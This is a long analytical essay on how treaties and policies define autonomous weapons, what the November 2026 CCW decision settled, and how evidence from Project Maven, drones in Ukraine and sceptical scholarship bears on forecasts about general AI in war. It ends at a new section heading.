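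On this reading, paragraph 25 appears to cover some weapons that few people think of as killer robots. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since the early 1980s, seems to be one of them because it can fire at a crewed aircraft without an order from its operator, although it is meant mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, which have no one on board.

The paragraph does not mention AI or machine learning, and a United Nations transcript shows that Nigeria's delegate praised it as "technologically neutral". Years earlier, *Target profiles* (2020), by the British advocacy group Article 36, proposed a similar approach. It would base rules on a weapon's target profile, whether that is a radar's pulse pattern or the learned appearance of a tank.

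### Four systems put to the test

Harpy, the Israeli missile that finds radars without machine learning, meets both definitions. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), also by Sari, describes how the weapon compares incoming signals with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and breaks off its attack if the matching radar stops transmitting. People compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon picks the individual radar. The Pentagon's directive binds only US forces, but an American copy of Harpy would count as autonomous under it. Harpy also meets the definition in paragraph 25, because "hostile radars" is a category and not a specific target.

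Sari contrasts Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise types of target in camera images after learning what they look like. Both weapons fall into the same legal category when they select their own targets, but they need quite different tests. Evidence that image classifiers fail in snow or unfamiliar terrain applies to the SPICE-250 but not to Harpy. Anyone who uses "autonomous weapon" to mean "weapon with machine learning" will therefore apply that evidence to some weapons it doesn't fit.

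A drone with last-stage visual guidance usually doesn't count as an autonomous weapon, although it uses machine learning. The pilot picks out a truck on the screen before the software takes over the steering. Because the pilot chose the truck, the Pentagon would call the drone semi-autonomous and paragraph 25 would exclude it. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation at the Geneva talks objected to draft wording that also referred to the moment of engagement, arguing that the essential question is who determines the target.

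The answer may change if the same drone can also search for trucks by itself. A US statement to the expert group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), used the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a tank and fires the missile at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank. The American classification depends on use, whereas the chair in Geneva emphasised capability. However, the exclusion for chosen targets depends on what people did in a particular attack, so it is unclear whether capability or use takes priority for a drone that can work both ways. A software update could give thousands of drones the ability to search without changing their appearance. Even a drone with no search mode might lose its truck under some trees and lock onto a different one that no person had chosen.

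The line is even harder to draw when a weapon is aimed at a group of targets. In a paper for the think tank CNAS (2021), Robert Work, who created Project Maven, describes an American missile that was to release six smaller munitions over a column of armoured vehicles. Each munition would pick its own vehicle, so no person would decide which crew to kill. The directive would still treat the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person had selected the column, and the chair's explanation suggests that paragraph 25 would exclude it too.

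Software that ranks targets for a human, such as Israel's Lavender, falls outside both definitions as long as a person decides on each attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), similarly describes a simpler tool, computer vision that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot respond to them, as AI in an assistance role. The definitions do not depend on how carefully the person decides. An intelligence officer told the Israeli magazine *+972* in 2024 that he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, while the army maintained that analysts check targets independently. Even if his account is accurate, his approval of each target would probably keep the system outside paragraph 25. A hasty approval can therefore exempt a system from the same UN report's requirement that humans exercise judgement and control over autonomous weapons.

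The new wording, "operating together", is looser and might bring some ranking software back in. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. Sari explains in an analysis for EJIL: Talk! that this excluded equipment a weapon could work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. In a network where a sensor finds a vehicle, a program elsewhere classifies it and another machine fires, the parts may change from one attack to the next. Sari thinks such parts could count merely because they can contribute, and that states might then have to give them the legal review required for new weapons. In den Bosch maintained that the change did not alter the meaning. On either view, ranking software would count only if it belonged to a combination that can attack without an operator's intervention.

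A language model that drafts strike plans falls outside the directive for the same reason. It may suggest which bridge to destroy, with what bomb and at what hour, but a commander has to adopt the plan and other people carry it out. If engineers let the model's tool calls fire missiles from a launcher, the combined system becomes an autonomous weapon, however the model works. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that in February 2026 Anthropic insisted in contract talks that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to govern such weapons. The directive excludes cyberspace systems, so it would also not apply to a language model that breaks into an enemy's computer network. Yet Klare reports that Washington became more cautious about frontier models in 2026 partly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was skilled at finding flaws in software.

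### Why the line runs through target selection

The law of war gives a reason to draw the line at selection. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their target is a military objective. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the weapon will strike that particular object.

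If a commander picks one rocket launcher, people can complete all four tasks before they fire. If a weapon searches for launchers, people can decide beforehand that launchers are lawful targets, but only the weapon can check whether the object in front of its sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. Delegating selection therefore means delegating part of a legal duty, whereas improving a weapon's autopilot does not.

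The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter view. As Sari summarises it, only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, and when they activate an autonomous weapon they must make that judgement for every strike that could follow. The ICRC would therefore limit the types of target, the area and the length of time. Sari objects that there is not yet any target to verify at activation, and that the ICRC's principle, taken literally, would outlaw every autonomous weapon, which the ICRC does not propose. The objection is strong for a weapon that roams over a city, but weaker for one that spends ten minutes over a stretch of sea where the only vessels are enemy warships, because a commander there can know in advance that any match will be a lawful target.

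The case for limiting rules to target selection is weaker if the aim is to prevent mistaken attacks from any cause. Blanchard and Bruun showed in their 2025 comparison for SIPRI that decision-support systems also shape the stages before an attack. An error in a risk score or an old address can therefore enter the process days before anyone chooses a weapon. A person then performs the legal check, but uses information that the software has gathered and sorted. Because rules on autonomous weapons concentrate on the machine that carries out the strike, they don't cover the software that put the wrong house on the target list.

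### The November 2026 decision

The September report contained less than many governments wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also narrows the applicable law from all international law to the law of war.

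Those cuts matter most for weapons that rely on machine learning. An engineer can list the signals that Harpy will attack, but only extensive testing shows what a neural network will classify as a tank. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) had called the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable essential. In den Bosch later described the adopted text as requiring, more generally, that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. It is debatable how much testing that implies.

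The ICRC also regretted that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and no longer limited targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to its route. The bus is a lawful target while it carries the soldiers and a protected object afterwards, but it looks the same to a camera throughout, so better image recognition would not solve the problem.

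By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty, Human Rights Watch reported. Seventy of them belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That was a majority of its members, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. At that month's preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate said that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

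On 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The members did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, so CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) could describe the decision as one with "no firm commitment to rein them in".

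The definition may also change. The chair calls paragraph 25 a working characterisation, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph does not prejudge later characterisations. Drafters of a binding text will probably reconsider what "operating together" means and how to treat a weapon that can work in two modes, because the definition would then bind their governments.

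### Broader texts on AI in the military domain

Three other sets of texts cover decision support and language models as well as weapons. None of them is legally binding.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. A year later it adopted another, which led to consultations in New York in May 2025. It also adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain so that other uses of AI would get some attention. That resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. A follow-up resolution in late 2025 provided for informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva during 2026.

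The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. It has the widest scope of the three. Its examples of military AI include weapons, decision support, intelligence work, and software for payroll and recruitment. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

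The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, also cover the whole range of military AI. Companies and researchers attend alongside governments. According to a SIPRI essay, the summits have no authority to make law. Their political weight has also declined, since only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the closing document, and the United States and China did not.

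The table applies the four-system test to the Political Declaration as well.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | UN report, paragraph 25 | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, radar-seeking, no machine learning | Yes, as autonomous | Yes | Yes, as autonomy |
| Drone with last-stage visual guidance | Yes, as semi-autonomous | No, if a person chose the specific target | Yes |
| Software that ranks targets for a human | No | No, unless it belongs to a combination that can attack without an operator | Yes |
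| Language model that drafts strike plans | No | No, with the same exception | Yes |

The declaration covers all four systems, but it can include few requirements specific to any of them. A requirement to test systems means flights over realistic terrain for the drone and something quite different for the language model. The US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of June 2026 also covers AI across the national security agencies, but Directive 3000.09 is still more informative about what a missile may do after launch.

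### Two mistaken expectations

People often treat a treaty on autonomous weapons as governance of military AI in general. The association of autonomous weapons with AI encourages this error. CNA's headline refers to "AI killer robots", and in a debate on autonomous weapons, Russia's delegate discussed the law that applies to weapons using AI technologies. But paragraph 25 includes Harpy, which doesn't use AI, and normally excludes the drone with visual guidance, which does.

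*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) moves between autonomous weapons and general-purpose AI. It starts with talks between the United States and China on AI, then turns to the race for "superintelligence" and the UN Secretary-General's call to ban killer robots. Kritski and Almeida justify state intervention partly by pointing to cyberattacks on hospitals and the development of biological weapons. They don't claim that a ban would solve all of these problems, and they expressly set aside fears of machines exterminating humanity. But the only specific prohibition in the essay is the ban on killer robots, which would do almost nothing about an AI system that helps someone design a pathogen. A government could deliberately blur the same distinction by signing a treaty on autonomous weapons and announcing that it had dealt with the dangers of military AI, while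 its officers kept approving targets from a ranked list of names.

The opposite error is to fault such a treaty for failing to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). People worry about AGI because it might speed up weapons research, break into critical computer systems or escape its developers' control, and none of these requires a machine to select and engage a target. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also has no obvious authority over how a company trains a model. A critic might fairly complain that diplomats spent 13 years on drones while companies built systems that could outthink people, but that is a complaint about how governments divided their attention, not about the treaty. If an army did let an AGI choose targets and fire, paragraph 25 would apply to the combination just as it does to Harpy.

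Defenders of the narrow approach reply that a treaty needs a clearly limited scope so that states can tell what they have promised not to do. The drafters in Geneva deliberately chose such a scope. The SIPRI essay, written while the expert group was still at work, describes the choice as a trade-off between comprehensiveness and focus. Adding decision support could reopen the definition and take the talks "back to square one", and adding human rights or the risk of escalation would make the discussions longer or shallower.

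General-purpose models would be especially hard to restrict. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that the data, algorithms and computing power behind them have both civilian and military uses, and that a model built for customer support can be repurposed for intelligence analysis. One of his proposals is to restrict particular weapon platforms instead. His example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

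The comparison partly supports the case for a narrow treaty. Defining the weapon clearly tells governments what they are promising, but it doesn't make compliance easy to verify. Inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a pilot to choose a target. The argument also doesn't show that the treaty's boundary is in the right place. Target-ranking software is fairly well defined too, and a separate agreement could require, for instance, that an officer see the evidence behind each recommendation and record a reason for approving it. Governments could negotiate that agreement without reopening paragraph 25.

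## From drones and target recognition to conclusions about general AI

A forecast of how AI will change war depends on which systems the forecaster has in mind. Sceptics have mostly drawn on object detectors, drones and game-playing programs, because armed forces and laboratories have had years to test them. Their conclusions often extend to AI in general, and a few extend to AGI. Whether such an inference holds depends on what causes the limits that sceptics cite in the tested systems.

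### Tanks, snow and jungle

The best-known accuracy figures for a military system in use come from an article about Project Maven that Bloomberg published in February 2024. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven's software, whose accuracy fell to about 30 per cent in snow.

These numbers resemble recall, so they don't show how often the soldiers or the software mistook a lorry for a tank. They are also nearly three years old and describe one product.

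The US Army developed that product in exercises that were fairly easy for a detector. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces Bloomberg's description of one at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, on a summer evening in 2020. The program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The defence news site C4ISRNET describes a similar exercise from late 2020, in which the algorithm had to find an inflatable tank in the open. It succeeded, but in a war, reporting an inflatable tank as a tank would mean mistaking a decoy for a real target.

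Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an older, higher figure. A week after its combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017, Maven's first algorithm reportedly identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. That algorithm processed video from small ScanEagle drones and had different things to find, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't show that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024.

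Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter, offers a more useful comparison in her 2026 book about Maven. According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The fall in the Philippines was at least as steep as the one Bloomberg reported for snow, which suggests that much of the trouble with snow is that it makes an unfamiliar background.

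Some widely quoted figures for Maven measure staffing or speed, not accuracy. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. At the same error rate, processing five times as many targets would also produce five times as many mistakes.

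Analysts disagree about whether the extra speed makes targeting less rigorous. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, concludes that the software can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour, partly because people can check the labels. Manson thinks the pace is eroding people's ability to check. An error rate for the whole process, including the people involved, would help settle the question, which staffing and speed figures can't do.

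*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm from US strikes rose after the software arrived, and it found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. The comparison can't show that Maven caused the rise, because in March 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia and the number of strikes went up. But the finding counts against the claim by officials and companies that the software made strikes safer, since they should be able to point to an improvement somewhere.

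The news site The Intercept headlined its version of the story *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The "AI" was an early program for recognising objects. A reader who saw the headline in November 2026, when the U.S. military was using chatbots, could easily take it as evidence about chatbots.

### Hit rates of drones in Ukraine

The other figures people often quote concern drones that use visual guidance in the last stage of flight. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of Ukrainian attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit then needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

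The two halves of the estimate fit together. If each drone hits with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. That is between five and ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. The chance of at least one hit from *n* drones is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A unit would need 15 drones to have a 90 per cent chance of hitting a truck if each drone had a 15 per cent chance of hitting it, but only 2 if each had a 75 per cent chance.

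Estimates of hit rates without such guidance depend on who is counting and what they count. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in early 2025 that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served with a drone team there, counted hits in 43 per cent of his team's sorties. His figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the team turned down because of weather, technical faults or jamming. A manufacturer could therefore double the apparent benefit of its guidance module by choosing a low baseline.

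Bondar's estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and it measures something quite different from Bloomberg's figures. Typically, a pilot finds the target and the software only has to track it for the last few hundred metres. A drone could score 80 per cent on this measure without being able to tell a truck from an ambulance. Most of the gain comes from no longer needing the radio link, and both armies have also removed that need without AI, by flying drones on fibre-optic cable.

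Sceptics of "military AI" can therefore quote the figure of 30 per cent in snow, and enthusiasts the figure of 80 per cent in Ukraine. Both numbers are about small vision models, and neither measures how well a language model plans, writes code or advises a general.

Current Affairs' *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use* explains well why the models on drones are weak. A small drone has about 30 minutes of battery life and can use little of its power for computing. It has to react almost instantly, and its video is noisy. A large vision model could find every head in clear footage of a busy street, while one small enough for a drone would probably fail on poor footage. The essay also points out that Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, is "nothing like ChatGPT". But it adds, with almost no argument, that language models have little military value at present. The Maven Smart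 System's increase from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day is hard to reconcile with that claim.

The Hoover Institution essay on AI in war attributes the continued use of human pilots in Ukraine to unreliable software. This is one of several reasons, as a human pilot is also cheap and needs no onboard computer. The essay rightly limits its claim about unreliability to AI "of any currently fielded variety".

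### What the sceptics examined and what they concluded

Academic sceptics rely more on arguments about what war requires than on accuracy figures. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue from economics that machine learning makes prediction easier. They define prediction as filling in missing information, which includes recognising a tank. Cheaper bread increases the demand for butter, and easier prediction likewise increases the demand for data and judgement. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short summary of their study, illustrates judgement with the decision to carry an umbrella. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble. In war, data are often bad and people disagree about aims, so Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that greater reliance on AI will make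 people more important.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by how much data is available and how easily people can define their goals in advance. Logistics and administration have plenty of data and clear goals, so machines can take over much of the work. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines need to work together. They expect dangerous errors, such as a weapon firing on civilians, when targeting has clear goals but sparse data. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, which lack both good data and clear goals.

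The scheme covers far more than drones, but it is properly limited, because the 2020 paper attributes the excitement about AI to machine learning, not to progress towards AGI. The paper's examples of success are route planning, image recognition, translation, advertising and games. The limit is easy to miss in the 2022 article's subtitle, "Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War", because it doesn't specify a date or type of system.

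In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the stronger claim that command depends on abduction while machine learning depends on induction, and that neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction. Induction generalises from many cases, while abduction guesses at the explanation that would best account for what someone has observed. If an enemy brigade stops using its radios, for example, it may be preparing to attack, withdrawing or repairing its equipment, and a commander can't tell which by counting past silences. They say this limit applies to tactical command as well as strategy.

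Formally they restrict this to "narrow" AI. But they add in an endnote, citing a book by the computer scientist Erik Larson, that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research programme could lead to it. In their view, then, the restriction excludes nothing. The journal received their manuscript on 3 November 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and accepted it the following July. Their notes on what AI can do refer mostly to chess and Go programs, simulated dogfights and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*.

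Hunter and Bowen's argument has a gap even for the systems they had in mind, because "induction" describes how developers train a network and doesn't settle what inferences the trained network can make. The proofs that language models write, for example, are deductions. When a language model debugs software, it proposes a cause for the failure, tests it, and tries another if the first was wrong, which looks a lot like abduction. These examples don't show that such a model can guess what an enemy brigade is doing, since a commander can't rerun a battle to test each guess the way a programmer can rerun a program. Hunter and Bowen may be right about command, but the difference between induction and abduction doesn't prove it.

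Others have since applied Hunter and Bowen's argument to newer systems. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute quotes their account of command with approval and warns that generative AI could lead to "minotaur drift", in which officers slide into taking direction from the machine. The essay uses an argument shaped by game programs to support a conclusion about chatbots. Its warning still holds because it also rests on automation bias, which depends much more on the people using the software than on how the software works. Hunter and Bowen have themselves widened the claim. Notes to an episode of the podcast Angry Planet quote the line that "targeting things is a command decision", which would extend the claim to much of what Maven does.

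*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and colleagues, examines the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It finds that drones are vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare and need support from other forces, and it concludes that drones alone do not produce revolutionary effects. This conclusion stays close to the evidence, but most of the drones in those wars had a human pilot on the ground, so the study provides little evidence about AI of any kind. A reader who cites it against claims about general AI has to extend its findings from human-piloted drones to military AI, and then from military AI to general AI.

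A 2023 essay in Just Security uses evidence about drones to draw conclusions about AI in general. It disputes the assumption that "AI wins wars" and fairly points out that companies such as Palantir had offered no figures to support their claims about Ukraine. One of its examples of how armies can beat AI without AI is Russia's use of radio jammers against Ukrainian drones. But jamming works by cutting a drone's link to its human pilot, and onboard visual guidance is one remedy, so the example shows what can happen to a drone with too little AI. The essay's other suggestions, such as inventive camouflage and tactics that the training data didn't cover, support its case better.

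Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the modest effect of today's drones is no guide to how AI could change warfare in the long run. In an interview recorded in October 2025, he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that people still flew most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control and that the front lines hardly moved. Drones even seemed to contribute to the stalemate, because neither side could gather troops for an assault without being seen from above. But he expects a dramatic change over several decades from AI in command and control, where software could coordinate thousands of machines without the layers of officers that human limits make necessary.

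Several recent authors state the limits of their work. Erskine and Miller (2026), introducing a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, say in their abstract that they are concerned with existing technologies. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, says that advantage will come from well-designed combinations of people and machines, not from replacing military judgement with faster computation. A note at the end of the foreword discloses that AI assisted with the text.

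### Sorting the limits by their causes

Nobody can tell from a percentage alone whether a general-purpose model will share a detector's limit, so the first step is to ask why the fielded system failed.

| Cause of the limit | Example | Does it bind a general model? | Could general AI change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce training images | One Maven algorithm might need 10,000 labelled pictures | Not necessarily, but its accuracy needs its own test | Yes, by labelling pictures or generating artificial ones |
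| Small onboard chips and batteries | A drone with 30 minutes of flight | No in a headquarters; yes on the drone | Partly, by helping engineers to build smaller models |
| Sensor physics | A tank entirely under snow or trees | Yes, if the sensor recorded no trace of it | Partly, by combining sensors or choosing where to look next |
| Enemy adaptation | Decoys, jamming, new tactics | Yes | Yes, but for both sides |
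| Logistics | Shells, fuel, spare drones | Yes | Slowly, through planning and production |
| Military organisation | Secrecy rules, rival services, disputed aims | Yes, as long as people run the organisation | Perhaps, by taking over staff work |

Even where general AI removes one limit completely, the others put a ceiling on the benefit. Suppose that an attack by a drone that finds its own target succeeds only if the drone reaches the area, recognises the target, hits it and explodes. If the chances are 70, 60, 80 and 90 per cent and are independent of one another, the attack succeeds about 30 per cent of the time:

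0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30.

Perfect recognition would raise this to only about 50 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why somebody can be right that AI will soon recognise tanks perfectly and still overestimate what an army will gain. A general model might also improve the other three factors, for instance by planning better routes or finding a fault in a fuse design. A forecaster who expects that should say which factor will improve and how.

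Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI succeeds in business because institutions supply the shared standards, enforceable rules, agreed goals and many repetitions of the same task that it needs. A ride-sharing company has records of millions of journeys, while a general may fight one major war in a career, against an enemy who wants the records to be misleading. Lindsay grants that current machine learning seems less brittle than the AI of the 1980s, but his argument doesn't depend on brittleness, so he can extend it to systems like ChatGPT with little difficulty. The argument is weaker where general models need less of what institutions supply, for example if they can learn a new task from a page of instructions instead of a million examples.

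Bloomberg's comparison implies that the soldiers and the software were looking at the same pictures of tanks. If so, the pictures contained enough information for people to get 84 per cent right, and sensor physics cannot explain why the software got only 60 per cent. Most of that gap must then come from the model and its training, and a better model could close it. The soldiers may have got the other 16 per cent wrong because the tanks were blurred or hidden, because of human error, or both.

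The figure for snow is harder to explain because there is no matching figure for soldiers looking at snowy pictures. If their score also fell to 30 per cent, the snow was hiding the tanks, but if it stayed near 84, the software had seen too few tanks in snow. The fall in the Philippines makes the second explanation more likely, since people walking in front of jungle are not necessarily harder to see. Onboard chips probably did not cause the poor results in the Fort Liberty exercises, because the program analysed satellite pictures for a command post and did not have to fit on a drone.

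So we can infer little about the limits of general AI from the 30 per cent figure. But a frontier model would not necessarily do better. Its developers trained it mainly on ordinary pictures, few of which show a snow-covered tank from orbit, so it might do worse than a small detector trained on 10,000 suitable images. It could, however, help the detector's developers produce those images. The enemy could still try to fool either system by painting its tanks white or putting out inflatable decoys.

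### Judgement and command

Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that machines lack judgement can be sorted by cause in the same way, after separating two kinds of judgement. In the first, a government or commander decides what to value, such as whether a town is worth 500 lives. In the second, officers work out what those values require in situations nobody foresaw. For example, a lieutenant who knows the colonel's aims might change the plan because a bridge is down.

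Predictions cannot settle what people should value. If a cabinet disagrees about whether to defend an ally, a model can forecast the consequences of each choice, but the ministers may still disagree even if they all accept the forecast. This limit is political, and it would apply to an AGI as much as to a target-recognition system, as long as people still want the war to serve their own aims. They could let a machine make the choice, but they would be giving up authority, and the machine's skill at prediction would not by itself justify that.

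In 2020, the obstacle to automating the lieutenant's kind of judgement was largely technical. Goldfarb and Lindsay explained that software could act alone only where people had specified in advance what to do under which conditions. They compared this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one standard treatment, but diabetes and depression vary so much between patients that a doctor has to decide each time. Language models have weakened that obstacle because they can apply an instruction to a case that the person giving it never described, so the 2020 argument no longer rules out automating such judgements. The models may apply instructions badly, and a wrong guess about a colonel's intentions can kill people, but how often they make such mistakes has to be tested.

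Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, rejects this conclusion even for AGI, meaning a single system that exceeds people in all cognitive areas. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He says that goals, values and meanings are as much a human function now as in the Bronze Age, and quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland was writing about programs that followed hand-written rules, but Lindsay argues that language models still have no stake in the world.

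That may be true, and it matters for responsibility, since nobody can court-martial a model, but it is a much weaker basis for forecasting ability. Chess programs win without caring whether they win, and general-purpose models prove hard theorems though they may care no more about mathematics. These examples don't refute Lindsay, who accepts that machines will beat people at many specific tasks, but they make a probability of approximately zero over 16 years very hard to defend.

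Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts, but not to end strategic surprise. His reasons include information that nobody could collect, corrupted data, legal limits, classification barriers and deception by an enemy's AI. Almost all of these problems come from outside the model, so they apply to general AI too. Brenner also says that AI "cannot be relied on for judgment", but this claim needs a separate argument, because missing information hampers human judgement as well.

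Scharre gives the historical example of VRYAN, a computer system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to warn of an American surprise attack, using signs such as the stocks in blood banks. The KGB judged its officers by how much information they brought in, so they filled the system with worthless reports. A more sophisticated program might have detected that the reports were suspicious, but it could not have produced the true ones. Scharre adds that nobody can properly test such a system, because there are no surprise nuclear attacks to test it on. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, raise the related worry that armed forces increasingly fight a "one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy". A general model could read far more kinds of material than a target detector, including speeches and local newspapers, and so might work with a richer picture,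 but it would still depend on what somebody had recorded.

Supporters of AI in command face the same questions about causes. An article in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should shape operational and strategic decisions because robots and electronic warfare are making battles faster and more complex, and that the AI's best advice may be brilliant but incomprehensible. Speed is a good reason to automate missile interception but a weaker reason to accept a campaign plan that no one understands, since a commander usually has hours or days to ask for the reasoning behind it.

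### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can reply that enthusiasts always say the latest technology is an exception. According to the Hoover essay, the *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy's Perceptron, an early neural network, would soon walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the Marine Corps University, retells an old and probably invented story about the Vietnam War. Officials fed all their data into a computer on a Friday and asked when they would win. On Monday they found a card with the answer "You won in 1965."

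Lindsay's 2023 article describes a real case from 1985, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas objected that the software would have to work the first time, against weapons and decoys whose features nobody could know beforehand, in a war lasting between 30 and 90 minutes. Programmers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but here they would have no chance to. Parnas thought the AI of his day would not help, and he expected that another 20 years of research would not change this. Lindsay comments that 20 years was far too conservative. Because Parnas's reasons concerned testing and an uncooperative enemy, they still applied to later software.

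This is a serious argument from experience, because most of the revolutions in automated warfare promised since the 1950s did not happen. But the record mixes two kinds of prediction. Enthusiasts have repeatedly overestimated how much a new technology would change war, while sceptics have repeatedly underestimated what software would learn to do. Lindsay himself notes that machine learning succeeded at translation and image recognition, where older AI had stumbled. The record gives good grounds for doubting that general AI will quickly transform war, but much weaker grounds for doubting that it will learn to do what people now call impossible for it.

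The sceptics also point out, correctly, that only fielded systems supply combat evidence. Success at games, examinations and programming does not show how a system will perform while an enemy is trying to deceive it, and the makers of military AI have strong reasons to exaggerate. This justifies asking the makers for results from the field, but results for detectors do not show how language models would perform. Where a system has no combat evidence, analysts should be very uncertain about it, and borrowing a figure from a different system only hides that uncertainty.

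Evidence about general models in combat is also beginning to accumulate. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book, Maven's software reportedly supported US forces in the war against Iran and in the capture of Venezuela's president, both in the first half of 2026. The software included language models by then, so its record in those operations is partly a record of general AI. The increase from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day shows that the models made the process faster. A comparison of errors on the same targeting task, with and without the language models, would be much more useful to sceptics and enthusiasts than that figure or the one about tanks in snow.

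## From language models and AGI to conclusions about weapons

People also apply findings about language models to all targeting software, and forecasts about AGI to weapons. The original findings are often sound, but they are relevant to a weapon only if a general-purpose model is part of that weapon, chooses its targets or helps people build it. Many writers don't say which of these they mean.

### An accuracy of 50 per cent

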